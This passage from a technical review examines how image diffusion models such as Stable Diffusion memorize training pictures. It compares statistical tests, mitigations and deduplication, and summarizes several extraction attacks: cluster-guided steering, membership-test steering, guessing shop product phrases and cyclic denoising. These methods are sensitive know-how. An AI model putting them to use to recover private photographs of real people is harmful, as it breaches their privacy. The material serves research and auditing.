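If $s_i$ is the median score of suspected image $i$ and $s_{c_j}$ that of control $j$, the p-value with $N$ controls is

$$p_i=\frac{1+\#\{j:\,s_{c_j}\ge s_i\}}{N+1}$$

An image that beats all 300 controls gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/301. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,k/61$ and accepts the $k$ images with the smallest p-values. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted images at or below 5 percent, but it gives no guarantee about any one image.

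The procedure accepted 36 of the 61 images. At $k=36$ the limit is 0.0295, so up to seven of the 300 controls could score at least as high as an accepted image. The weakest accepted image had a median score of 0.20, far below the usual cut-off of 0.5, but typical controls scored about 0.05.

Random images are the wrong baseline for this test. Majhi and Bagchi checked whether generated pictures resembled the suspected image more than they resembled random images, and got 596 false discoveries from 2,365 controls, or about one in four. The caption describes its own image, so a new picture that follows the caption will look more like that image than like a random one. Step 2 deals with this by giving the controls the same advantage.

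A subtler mistake is to pool single pictures from many controls and draw random sets from the pool. Some captions consistently produce pictures closer to their source than others do, and mixing the captions averages out those differences. This makes the baseline about three times too narrow and raises the number of accepted images to 47.

To check the correct version of the test, Majhi and Bagchi repeatedly set aside 61 controls and treated them as suspects. The test accepted any of them in only 0.01 percent of 20,000 trials. It also needs few pictures, since two per suspected image gave about the same total. However, the auditor needs the training images and a list of suspects, so the test can confirm copies found by a method like the 2023 search but can't replace it.

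The comparison with controls is slightly uneven. The pictures for a suspected image come from many prompts, including machine-made variations, while those for a control all come from one real caption. Some of the variations may produce the copy less reliably, which would lower the median and make the test miss real copies.

### One set of images, several totals

The median also misses occasional copying. If a model reproduces an image 10 percent of the time, the median score will look ordinary. Majhi and Bagchi therefore ran a version that uses the highest score out of 12 pictures for both suspects and controls. The table compares the rules on the same 61 images.

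| Rule | Images counted as copied |
|---|---:|
| Reverse image search and human check (Hong and colleagues) | 61 |
| Highest SSCD score, compared with controls | about 46 |
| Median SSCD score, with a less cautious correction | 44 |
| Any SSCD score above 0.5, without controls | 39 |
| Median SSCD score, compared with controls | 36 |
| Near-identical pixels at 64 × 64 | 5 |

The fixed cut-off of 0.5 works better here than the criticism might suggest. Only one of the 2,365 control pictures exceeded it. Of the nine images it found that the median test missed, most seem to be real copies that appear only occasionally. Majhi and Bagchi acknowledge this, but they object that the rule has no known error rate and that an image with more generated pictures has more chances to pass.

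The choice between comparing pixels and comparing embeddings produces the largest gap in the table. Most of the copying that *MemBench* records is of layout. Only 39 of the 1,826 pictures generated from the trigger prompts, or 2.1 percent, were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced five images.

For template copies, the auditor also has to decide whether to compare each generated picture with a single training image or with a set of them. Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion 2 with 164 suspected images, mostly flooring photographs, and compared each generated picture with the training image that belonged to its caption. The test accepted none of them. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 generated pictures scored above 0.5 against at least one of the 164 images, because the model was reproducing the room but not the particular carpet named in the caption.

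When they compared each picture with all 164 images instead, the test selected 189 of the 197 prompts. They caution that an unmemorized caption about flooring might also have scored higher than the controls, which were ordinary captions in this version. But the prompts' typical score was 0.72 and no control exceeded 0.16, so the difference in subject is unlikely to explain most of the result.

### Testing a whole model

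Majhi and Bagchi also propose the swap test, which checks whether a model copies at all. It requires a set of training images and an equal number of similar images that were not used in training. The auditor counts how many generated pictures are near-copies of images in each set and takes the difference, then shuffles the labels "training" and "unseen" many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the model has memorized nothing, the difference under the real labels should be typical of the differences under the shuffled labels.

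They tested the count of near-copies on 29 small generators, including diffusion models and GANs, for which they knew how much copying took place. The count detected all four generators that clearly copied and wrongly flagged none of the 24 that did not. The remaining generator was borderline. An older test from 2020 wrongly flagged 10 of the 24. It checks whether generated pictures are closer to the training set than unseen real pictures are, so it wrongly flags a model that produces only very typical pictures, because typical pictures are close to everything.

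The swap test is exact only if the training images were chosen at random. Stable Diffusion has no set of images left out of training at random, so Majhi and Bagchi used training images that it hadn't memorized. One of their checks suggests that these were not a perfect match.

### Mitigations under the new test

Several methods are meant to stop a trained model from generating memorized images. Some insert random words or numbers into the prompt. Another changes how much attention the image network gives each part of the text. Wen and colleagues' method adjusts the encoded prompt before generation so that it has less influence on the noise prediction. Majhi and Bagchi applied each method to the suspected images and the controls, then repeated the median test.

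| Mitigation | Accepted by the median test | Images with any score above 0.5 | Pictures scoring above 0.5 (of 1,811) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 |
| Four random words or word pieces | 11 | 22 | 171 |
| Four random numbers | 10 | 22 | 181 |
| Changed attention | 6 | 17 | 114 |
| Adjusted prompt, benchmark setting | 0 | 21 | 73 |
| Adjusted prompt, stronger setting | 0 | 9 | 21 |

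The improvement is real, since the median score of all 36 images fell under every method while the controls' scores hardly changed. Majhi and Bagchi contrast this with the benchmark's rule, under which the mitigations only roughly halve memorization. That is true if we count the images with at least one score above 0.5. But Hong and colleagues had already shown a large improvement by publishing the share of pictures above 0.5, which fell from 45 percent to between 6 and 9 percent at similar settings.

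Some generated images may be copies even when none are accepted. At the rate seen in the controls, fewer than one of 1,811 pictures should score above 0.5 by chance, but 73 did with the adjusted prompt at the benchmark setting. Someone trying to extract a photograph needs only one good copy, so a developer should use the highest score instead of the median when judging whether a mitigation protects privacy.

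Averages can also hide differences between exact copies and template copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* tests only prompts that initially score above 0.7, because including weakly memorized prompts makes any mitigation look better. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, its method reduced the average score for exact copies from 0.88 to 0.08, close to the level of Majhi and Bagchi's controls, but for template copies only from 0.78 to 0.52.

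### What this changes for the 2023 count

The missing baseline does little to weaken the case that the 94 images that met the pixel threshold are copies. A caption makes a new picture resemble its training image in content, but rarely brings it within a pixel distance of 0.15. The generated portrait of Barack Obama was more than 0.3 away from every training image. Plain backgrounds can produce a close pixel match by chance, but the team checked for such matches by eye, and each candidate had also recurred in at least ten of 500 outputs.

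Carlini and colleagues could have strengthened their case by measuring how often unmemorized captions pass the same checks. They knew that a fixed distance threshold can fail. On CIFAR-10 it mostly matched blue skies and green landscapes, so there they judged each distance relative to the distances to other training images. For Stable Diffusion, the best substitute for the missing measurement is their inspection of the 1,000 highest-ranked images. They rejected almost 900, which shows that they did not accept every resemblance. The 13 images accepted by eye alone are less secure, because another person might have judged them differently.

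The choice of measure matters more for what the 2023 count of 94 leaves out. On the *MemBench* images, comparing embeddings with controls found seven to nine times as many copies as comparing pixels. That ratio does not apply to the 2023 count, because *MemBench* contains many template copies and Majhi and Bagchi used a different pixel threshold. But the 2023 count clearly covers only the strictest kind of copying.

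### Later studies with looser scores

The lack of a baseline matters less when a study starts from prompts already known to trigger copies and measures a large change, as in Kim and No's experiments with blanking out parts of a caption. Majhi and Bagchi's controls make their results easier to interpret. The average score without the filler is 0.07, about the level of an unmemorized image. Without the caption's own words, it is 0.42, which is below the usual cut-off but still far too high for ordinary resemblance.

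Estimates of how often copying occurs in normal use are much more vulnerable to false matches. Somepalli and colleagues got their figure of 1.2 percent by searching the training data for each picture's closest match. The single false match among 2,365 controls is weak evidence that such a search is reliable, because each control picture was compared with only one image. If one unrelated pair in a billion scored above 0.5, a search through 12 million images, the number in the team's earlier study, would find a false match for about 1.2 percent of pictures even if the model had copied nothing.

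The real rate of false matches may be much lower, and some of the matches shown in the paper are convincing. An auditor could measure the false-match rate by running the same search on an equally large set of similar pictures posted online after LAION collected its data, and subtracting the matches found there from the original count.

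## Extracting images when no training caption is known

The original attack requires training captions, which are no help with an unconditional model because it takes no prompt. Researchers have found several other ways to make a model reproduce its training images, but they still need the training set, a list of known copies or a web search to confirm that an image is a copy.

### Searching a small training set directly

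Carlini and colleagues first tested whether diffusion models that take no prompt memorize training images. They trained 16 of these unconditional models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 images. They then generated 65,536 images from each model, just over a million in total, and searched them for copies of training images.

The ordinary l2 distance mostly matched plain skies and landscapes, even at a strict limit of 0.05, and distances between CLIP embeddings were no more reliable. The team therefore used a calibrated distance, which compares the distance to one training image with the average distance to the nearest ones:

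$$d_{\text{cal}}(g,x)=\frac{\ell_2(g,x)}{\alpha\,m(g)},\qquad m(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in N(g)}\ell_2(g,y)$$

Here $g$ is the generated image, $x$ is a training image, $N(g)$ contains the $n=50$ training images nearest to $g$, and $\alpha=0.5$. A low value of this calibrated distance means that $x$ is much closer to $g$ than the other neighbours are.

The team illustrate the measure with two generated images. The first was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it showed a blue sky and was about as close to many other pictures of blue skies, so they rejected it. The second was slightly further from its nearest training image, at 0.07, but almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away, so they accepted it. If the 50 nearest neighbours were 0.07 away on average in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the calibrated distances would be

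$$\frac{0.06}{0.5\times0.07}\approx1.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.07}{0.5\times0.2}=0.7$$

The 2023 paper doesn't give a cut-off, but Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 0.9 in *MGE*, a newer attack on the same kind of model. The choice of constants matters only moderately, because Carlini and colleagues found that the number of copies stayed within 30 percent of the original result for $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 and $n$ between 10 and 100.

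The calibrated distance would work badly on heavily duplicated web images. If all 50 nearest neighbours were copies of the same picture, they would be about equally far from the generated image, and the calibrated distance would be about 2 even for a perfect match. Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates, so an auditor would have to remove the duplicates from the neighbours first.

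The search found 1,280 distinct training images, about 2.5 percent of CIFAR-10, across 16 models that may each have memorized different pictures. When the team generated a million images from each of two published diffusion models trained on the whole dataset, they found only 232 and 301 copies. The same test on five published GANs found between 49 and 150 copies per model.

Carlini and colleagues treat the 16-model search as a measure of memorization, not a realistic attack, because it relied on the training set. They describe the test on published models as more practical because it needs no captions, but they also used the training set to identify copies in that test.

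The team also used CIFAR-10 to test whether removing duplicates prevents memorization. They used a program called imagededup to remove 5,275 near-duplicates, then trained again on the rest and generated another million images. The number of copies fell from 1,280 to 986, or by 23 percent. (The paper mentions only one retrained model. Since single models yielded only 232 and 301 copies, the 986 probably came from 16 retrained models.)

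Near-duplicates therefore explain only a small part of the memorization on CIFAR-10, probably because training on such a small dataset repeats every picture many times, even pictures without duplicates. Carlini and colleagues expect deduplication to help much more with large datasets, because memorization in Stable Diffusion was more closely tied to duplication.

### Steering toward clusters of similar images

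Random sampling is inefficient because the attacker can't direct the model toward images it has memorized. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, replace the missing prompt with labels made from the model's own output. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a set of images and compute an SSCD embedding for each.
2. Sort the embeddings into 100 clusters and discard any cluster whose members have an average cosine similarity to its centre below 0.5. Each remaining cluster becomes a label.
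3. Add different amounts of noise to the images and train a classifier to recognize their labels.
4. Generate new images, choosing a cluster at random for each and using the classifier to steer every denoising step toward it.

The steering adds a term to the direction in which the model would normally move the image:

$$s_{\text{guided}}=s_\theta(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(c\mid x_t)$$

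Here $s_\theta$ is the model's own direction and $p_\phi(c\mid x_t)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to cluster $c$ given the noisy image $x_t$. The gradient points toward images the classifier would more confidently place in the cluster, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. The idea is that a model that often reproduces the same training image will produce a tight cluster around it.

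Because training a separate classifier for Stable Diffusion would take too much computation, Chen and colleagues fine-tune a small set of added weights so that the model accepts the cluster labels directly. Both methods require white-box access but no captions or training images.

The team confirmed copies by comparing the generated images with the training data. They report the number of distinct training images matched as a percentage of the images generated. The table converts these percentages into counts for SSCD scores above 0.6, the strictest range they used. The middle method in the table steers generation with a standard classifier that wasn't trained to handle different noise levels.

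| Training data | Images generated | Plain sampling | Standard classifier | SIDE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA-HQ-FI (portraits) | 51,200 | 20 | 42 | 76 |
| CelebA-25000 (portraits) | 50,000 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| CelebA (portraits) | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 2,560 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LAION (Stable Diffusion v1.5) | 512,000 | 0 | about 15 | about 31 |

SIDE found the most copies on every dataset, but some of the differences come from a single image. The paper gives more prominence to a looser measure, by which 20.5 percent of SIDE's images for CelebA-25000 matched a training portrait, compared with 8.7 percent for the standard classifier. Those matches have SSCD scores between 0.4 and 0.5, below the usual cut-off for a copy. Two portraits might score that high just because the faces and poses are alike.

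The team trained the portrait models for 1,000 to 3,000 passes over the data, which makes memorization much more likely.

The Stable Diffusion result is a better test of a model trained on web data, but the team checked SIDE's output only against images from *MemBench*, which other researchers had already shown to be memorized. The count of about 31 copies therefore leaves out any new ones SIDE may have found. An attacker without such a list would still have to work out which of the 512,000 images were copies.

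Both comparison methods are named after Carlini in the paper, but neither is the original attack, which used training captions and a clique filter. So the results don't show that SIDE would beat that attack on Stable Diffusion.

Chen and colleagues also present a theorem that a model trained on one labelled group fits that group at least as well as a model trained on the whole dataset. They interpret this as showing that labels increase memorization. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit to the underlying distribution, and a model could achieve that fit without reproducing any particular image. The experiments are therefore better evidence for SIDE than the theorem is.

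### Steering with a membership test

A tight cluster can also consist of new images of a common subject. Mei and colleagues avoid relying on clusters by using membership inference to steer the model toward images that it seems to have been trained on. Their test measures

$$R_t(x)=\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x,0)-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x,0),\;t\right)\right\rVert$$

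The network first predicts the noise in a clean image $x$. The test then mixes that predicted noise into the image and runs the network again to predict it. $R_t$ measures the difference between the two predictions, which should be small for a training image. At selected denoising steps, the attack estimates the finished image and adjusts the step to reduce $R_t$.

This can produce badly drawn images that pass the test without resembling any training image. To prevent that, the attack averages the steering signal over four altered versions of the estimated image, which change its colour, size or position or cut out a patch. In CIFAR-10 tests, the attack produced 141 copies with all four alterations, up from 18 without them.

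The 141 copies came from 131,072 images generated by one model. With the same number of images, plain sampling found 55 copies using a slow sampler and 26 using a faster one, and the team's own reproduction of SIDE found 96. The team confirmed copies by applying a cut-off of 0.9 to the calibrated distance and then checking the matches by eye. This is much stricter than the test in SIDE, where the closest category on CIFAR-10 had distances of 1.35 to 1.4. With $\alpha=0.5$, a distance of 1.4 means the match is 30 percent closer than the average neighbour, and 0.9 means it is 55 percent closer.

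The improvement over plain sampling depends heavily on the settings. The attack found 141 copies at a steering strength of 70, but 70 at a strength of 60 and 58 at a strength of 80. It also splits each half-finished image into several branches that continue with different noise. Using four branches produced 141 copies, while two produced 60 and eight produced 65. Most of these alternatives found only slightly more copies than slow plain sampling, which found 55, although they took less time.

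Three runs on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, gave consistent totals of 346, 351 and 358, but the team report no repeat runs for CIFAR-10. An attacker would also struggle to find the best settings, because counting the copies at each setting requires the training set.

The attack normally needs white-box access to compute the adjustments. Mei and colleagues also estimated them by querying the membership score at slightly altered images, and still found 118 copies. They point out that an ordinary image-generation service wouldn't allow these queries.

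The test on Stable Diffusion v1.5 did use captions, taken from 500 of the most duplicated images in LAION, with 500 images generated for each caption. Sampling with steering produced 27 copies of training images. Without steering, slow sampling produced 7 and fast sampling produced 5.

The slow-sampling result also weakens the case that Imagen leaks more than Stable Diffusion. Seven copies from 500 captions is a rate of 1.4 percent, and the difference from Imagen's 2.3 percent could easily be due to chance. The new test used a different sampler and a later version of Stable Diffusion than the original search, but it suggests that the original rate was only 0.03 percent mainly because that search went much further down the list.

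### Guessing the names of products

Yarkoni and colleagues designed an attack that needs only the ability to send prompts. It relies on an informed guess that the training data includes pages from print-on-demand shops, so a short product name may be enough to make the model generate a template copy.

To find suitable names, the team asked ChatGPT for print-on-demand sites that appear in LAION-5B. They looked at the sites as they were in March 2021, because the last web crawl used for LAION-5B dates from April of that year. From the product categories they collected about 108 phrases, such as "unisex t-shirts" and "athletic shoes". They combined the phrases with six descriptors: "Galaxy", "Floral", "Abstract Art", "I Heart ML", "blue" and "red". Changing the descriptor changes the design on the product, so it is easier to see which parts of the picture stay the same.

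The team generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4 on a single graphics card. They identified 67 templates, which came from 43 of the 108 phrases. They report generating 25 to 50 images per prompt, but even 25 images for every combination of phrase and descriptor would total 16,200, so they probably didn't use all six descriptors with every phrase. The number of templates grew steadily as they added phrases, so they would probably have found more with a longer list.

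Yarkoni and colleagues compare the 67 templates they extracted using 108 phrases with the number of images the original attack extracted using 350,000 captions. The comparison shows how well the phrases work, but the original count was of near-exact copies of whole images, not templates.

The team looked for the sources with Google Lens reverse image search and on the shops' product pages. They found close matches for many of the generated images, but not all. A match on a shop's website does not show that the photograph was in the training data. They could trace a few images to LAION itself because earlier researchers had found the sources there.

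Some of the copied photographs show real people. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face, and the researchers identified someone in another generated image by name. This raises a different privacy problem from the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, which the model produced when prompted with her name, because someone who asks for a T-shirt has no reason to suspect that the person pictured is real.

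To see whether ordinary users write such prompts, the team searched two public collections. The phrases appeared in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts. The team then generated new images from 35 of the shortest prompts. Templates appeared for 8 of the 20 Midjourney prompts and 7 of the 15 Stable Diffusion prompts.

These rates probably overstate how often people get template copies, because the shortest prompts are the most similar to the phrases used in the attack. Even if 40 percent of the Midjourney prompts containing one of those phrases produced a template, that would be only about one in 1,400 prompts in the collection. But the search covered only the team's own phrases, and others may have the same effect.

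To test whether pairing a phrase with a template can cause this kind of copying, the team also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of a coffee mug in which only the design changed. When the designs were crude patterns pasted over the photographs, the model reproduced whole templates. With realistic designs, it mixed parts of different templates or copied single objects. Prompts for a "Tea Cup" also produced backgrounds that resembled the mug photographs, so an attacker's phrase may not have to match the original exactly.

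Because a short phrase is enough to produce a copy, defences that assume one particular caption triggers each copy may not work well. Yarkoni and colleagues tried one called BE-PRSS, which relies on variations of the user's prompt. It reduced the number of successful phrases that produced a template within three seeds from 28 of 43 to 22, and some of the altered prompts no longer produced the requested product.

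### Repeatedly adding and removing noise

Guessing phrases works only if the attacker knows something about the training data. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, describe an attack on Stable Diffusion v1.4 that needs neither a prompt nor a guess about the data. They add some noise to an image, have the model remove the noise, and repeat this thousands of times. The idea comes from physics, where repeatedly deforming a disordered solid can bring it into an arrangement that resists further change.

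One cycle can be written as

$$z_{n+1}=D_\gamma\!\left(\sqrt{a_\gamma}\,z_n+\sqrt{1-a_\gamma}\,\varepsilon_n\right)$$

where $z_n$ is the compressed image after $n$ cycles, $\varepsilon_n$ is fresh noise and $a_\gamma$ sets how much of the image remains in the blend. $D_\gamma$ stands for all the denoising steps needed to get back to a clean image. If the model has memorized a picture, it can restore that picture from a very noisy version. Once the process reaches such a picture, it therefore tends to return to it cycle after cycle.

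The amplitude $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back toward pure noise each cycle goes. With 50 denoising steps in a full run, an amplitude of 0.86 means adding enough noise to require 43 of them. The amplitude also affects what the attack finds:

- Between 0.1 and 0.4, the noise is too weak to change the overall layout. The process usually ends in a nearly uniform colour or a simple pattern.
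- At moderate amplitudes, it settles on simple images that recur across the web, such as company logos and "image unavailable" notices.
- At higher amplitudes, it escapes from these and can settle on more detailed pictures, such as product photographs and furnished rooms.
- Close to 1, each cycle erases nearly everything, so the results are almost independent images.

In one run at 0.86, the process started from an unrelated photograph and settled on a room with a yellow chair. It stayed there for more than 2,000 cycles before moving to a room with a white sofa. Within each room, the furniture stayed the same from cycle to cycle, while details such as the pictures on the wall kept changing.

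Sharma and Martiniani find candidates by measuring the cosine similarity between the compressed images from successive cycles. When the values stay near 1 for many cycles, the process has settled, and they inspect the image. High similarity alone isn't enough to identify a memorized picture, because blank images and simple patterns are just as stable.

The experiments took less than 1,000 hours in total on NVIDIA L40S graphics chips, compared with an estimated 35,000 to 112,000 hours on an A100 for the original attack. The chips differ, but the newer experiments clearly used far less computing. A single run of 10,000 cycles at an amplitude of 0.86 takes 430,000 denoising steps, about as many as the original attack used for 17 captions.

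Sharma and Martiniani checked the Stable Diffusion images by reverse image search and list web matches for about a dozen, including logos, golf bags, backpacks and the two rooms. As with the shop photographs, a match found in 2026 doesn't prove that the picture was in the training data. The evidence is strongest for the two rooms, because Somepalli and colleagues had already traced them to duplicated images in LAION.

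On CIFAR-10, the results could be compared with known training images. At an amplitude of 0.39, the process settled on an image of a car that Carlini and colleagues had also found to be memorized, and later on its mirror image. The runs started from CIFAR-10 training pictures, so this test doesn't show that the attack works there without any training data. The Stable Diffusion runs started from unrelated photographs, generated images or pure noise, so they didn't have this problem.

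The team also tested whether stability reliably indicates memorization. They used prompts to make Stable Diffusion generate five images known to be memorized, then removed the prompt and continued for 1,000 cycles. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz and a picture from a news story about the musician Prince each survived in four of five runs. A third image survived in one run, and the other two in none. A guessed prompt for the *Abbey Road* album cover produced only a loose version, which disappeared within a few cycles. Long survival without a prompt is therefore good evidence of memorization, but an image that disappears may still be memorized.

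The attacker must be able to add a chosen amount of noise to an image and then denoise the result. Anyone can do this with a downloaded model, but an ordinary text-to-image service returns only finished pictures. The attacker also can't choose which image to recover. Many runs converged on the same living-room scenes, so this method may be much better at finding a few very stable templates than at recovering a particular private photograph.

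Sharma and Martiniani give no total to compare with the 107 images from the original attack. They show a selection of the images they found and say they haven't measured what share of the memorized images the method can reach. For a comparable count, they would need to list every distinct image the runs settled on, find its source in LAION and apply the same pixel threshold of 0.15. Many of the room scenes might fail that test because the pictures on the wall keep changing.

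## Testing other and newer image generators

Most research on extraction still uses Stable Diffusion v1, a 2022 model whose training data contained many duplicates. Researchers have rarely repeated the whole attack on other generators. More often, they take prompts that made v1 copy training images and try them on another model. This takes little work, but it mostly finds images that both models memorized.

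### Webster's counts for six models

Webster compared six generators in 2023. He searched Stable Diffusion v2 with his one-step edge test, then tried prompts he already had on four more models. DeepFloyd IF is an open model that, like Imagen, draws a small picture and then enlarges it. Midjourney v4 was a commercial service with undisclosed training data. OpenJourney and Realistic Vision are fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion v1, which means that other developers trained it further on pictures they chose.

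| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Retrieved copies | Template copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 37 | 45 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Yes | 0 | 21 | 4 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | No | 14 | 29 | 73 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 15 | 32 | 90 |

A retrieved copy reproduces a whole training image, but not the one that belongs to the caption.

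The table suggests that removing duplicates works much better against exact copies of whole images than against template copies. According to Webster, the developers of Stable Diffusion v2 removed duplicates with a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays almost the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Exact copies fell from 71 to 4, while template copies fell only from 45 to 21. This may be because the hash caught repeated files but missed photographs of one room with different carpets.

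Webster writes that he found no exact copies in v2, yet his table lists four. He doesn't explain the discrepancy, but either figure is much lower than the one for v1.

The counts for DeepFloyd and Midjourney are lower bounds, because Webster did not search for prompts specific to those models. He gave DeepFloyd the 500 prompts that had scored highest on v1. For Midjourney, his table's caption describes the same 500 prompts, but his text describes about 100 that he entered by hand through the chat service Discord. The 15 copies from Midjourney would be a rate of 3 percent by the first count and 15 percent by the second. He also varied the number of denoising steps on Midjourney until a copy appeared, so some of these copies may not appear at ordinary settings.

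Webster suspects that Midjourney's developers had removed duplicates too, because the model returned so few exact copies. The evidence for this is weak, because seven of Midjourney's 15 copies reproduced a whole training image (two exact and five retrieved), whereas v2 and DeepFloyd produced no retrieved copies.

Fine-tuning did not remove the memorized pictures. OpenJourney returned about as many exact copies as v1, and Realistic Vision returned 19 more. V1 may also have copied some of the extra pictures, but with slightly too much distortion to pass the pixel threshold. Overall, both models returned fewer copies than v1 (116 and 137, compared with 153), but a developer who builds on an older model will probably still inherit most of what it memorized.

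### Searching each model for its own prompts

To compile *MemBench*, Hong and colleagues designed a search that needs no captions and can run on any model whose noise predictions are available. It looks for prompts with a high value of Wen and colleagues' score, which measures how much a prompt changes the network's first noise prediction. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a row of blank words.
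2. Pick one position at random and ask BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, for likely candidates.
3. Compute the score for each candidate and choose among them at random, favouring those with higher scores.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times (150 in the team's efficiency test) and keep the best prompt.
5. Generate 100 images from that prompt and use SSCD to look for groups of at least 20 similar ones.
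6. Look for the source of each group with a reverse image search, then have a person check the match.

In step 3, the chance of choosing a word that gives prompt $p$ is proportional to $e^{D(p)/K}$, where $D(p)$ is the score and $K$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. A search that always took the best word could get stuck on a prompt that no single change would improve.

The search took about two hours per memorized image on one A100. By the earlier estimates, the original attack took between 330 and 1,050 hours per image. These figures are for different kinds of image, because Hong and colleagues also counted template copies and confirmed their finds on the web instead of in the training data.

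The table compares the number of memorized images covered by Webster's prompts with the number in *MemBench*. Hong and colleagues counted pictures with the same layout as one, so the first figure for v1 is below Webster's own total of 153.

| Model | Images covered by Webster's prompts | Images in *MemBench* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | 111 | 151 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 25 | 55 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 17 | 51 |
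| Realistic Vision | 119 | 148 |

The new search made the largest difference for DeepFloyd, which Webster had tested only with prompts from another model. With those prompts, v1 appeared to have memorized more than six times as many images as DeepFloyd. In *MemBench*, the ratio is about three, so part of DeepFloyd's apparent advantage came from the choice of prompts. The new totals are also lower bounds, because Hong and colleagues ran out of time to search.

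Yarkoni and colleagues also found templates in DeepFloyd that they had not seen in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They had to pick out the copies by eye, because DeepFloyd's pictures had too little contrast for their clique filter.

### Whether removing duplicates caused the drop

Stable Diffusion v2 differs from v1 in more than its training data, so Webster's table can't show how much of the improvement came from removing duplicates. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, describes a more direct test. The developers compared two models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion v2.1, one trained after removing only exact duplicates and the other after also removing near-duplicates, defined as images with an SSCD score above 0.5.

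They then ran the 2023 procedure on both models at its original scale, generating 350 million images in all. They linked images with a tiled distance below 0.15. With a minimum clique size of ten, the filter flagged about one-fifth as many examples from the model trained without near-duplicates as from the other model. It also flagged fewer from that model at the other clique sizes they tried.

This effect is much larger than the 23 percent reduction on CIFAR-10, and it supports Carlini and colleagues' expectation that deduplication would help more on large datasets. The developers do not describe comparing the flagged images with the training images, so the flagged images are not confirmed copies. Counting them may understate the benefit, because if both models produced the same number of false alarms from plain backgrounds, real copies must have fallen by more than a factor of five.

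Two other features of the test could make deduplication look more effective than it is. Removing a near-duplicate also removes its caption, so the second model had probably never seen many of the captions used to test it. It might still reproduce the remaining picture when given the one caption that was kept. The developers also say the models were small and trained just for this test, and a larger model may memorize pictures that occur only a few times.

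Kim and No argue that the drop between v1.4 and v2.1 came mainly from a change in the text encoder, not from deduplication. Version 2.1 uses a different encoder, OpenCLIP, and pads short captions with a neutral token instead of repeating the end marker as v1.4 does. They found no sign that Stable Diffusion's developers made this change to reduce copying.

To support their argument, they changed the filler in v1.4 to an exclamation mark and kept the rest of the model the same. For captions known to trigger exact copies, the average SSCD score against the model's usual output dropped to 0.14. When they also blanked out the end marker, the score dropped to 0.08, about the level of an unmemorized image.

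The experiment shows that v1.4 depends on its usual filler to retrieve a copy, but not that v1.4 would have memorized less if its developers had trained it with a neutral filler. The network might then have learned to retrieve the same pictures from other parts of the text. The test with and without near-duplicates is better evidence about what reduces memorization, because both models had the same architecture and the number of flagged examples fell by a factor of five. The change of filler may well have helped too. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train a model on duplicated data with each kind of filler.

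### Newer open models

Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the older image network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Two teams working on preventing copying have tried Webster's 500 prompts on it. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that only 39 prompts gave an SSCD score above 0.3, and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports 32.

Few of these can count as copies under the usual cut-off score of 0.5. The 39 prompts in the first study had an average score of 0.337. If the team selected them on that average, at most seven could have scored above 0.5. On Stable Diffusion v2.0, the average over all 500 prompts was already 0.333.

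These results show that Stable Diffusion 3 rarely reproduces the pictures that v1 is known to have memorized, but they can't show how much that model memorized from its own training data. Both papers leave a systematic study of such models to future work, and Kim and No write that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, a newer family of models from Black Forest Labs.

A shortage of known copies also limits research on other models. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* that no datasets of memorized images exist for models newer than v1.4. This claim is too broad, because Webster had published prompts for v2, as had Hong and colleagues, but it fairly describes most later models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes fine-tuning SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model from 2023, on 51 of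 Webster's prompts and their images to produce known copies for its experiments. This approach can test a defence, but it can't show what SDXL had memorized before the fine-tuning.

Yarkoni and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1 with shop phrases that had produced templates in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They found weaker and more altered copies in all three. On Midjourney v6.1, "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" still gave pictures that closely resembled a shop photograph, although v1.4 had produced a nearly exact copy.

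Images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes resembled the original photograph in only one element. The team prompted the model with an Amazon product description for a round beach towel, whose photograph older models had reconstructed. The new model no longer reproduced the whole photograph, but its images showed a person in a similar pose. The team could match these images to the source because they already knew the template from v1.4.

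That is a weak basis for calling the result memorization, because someone who already has a source in mind will notice any resemblance to it. Yarkoni and colleagues also give no success rates for the newer models, only examples. The T-shirt is more convincing because the generated image reproduces more of the photograph. An auditor could test the other examples with controls like those of Majhi and Bagchi, for example by checking whether the generated towel is closer to the suspected source than to other shops' photographs of the same kind of towel.

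### Commercial generators in 2026

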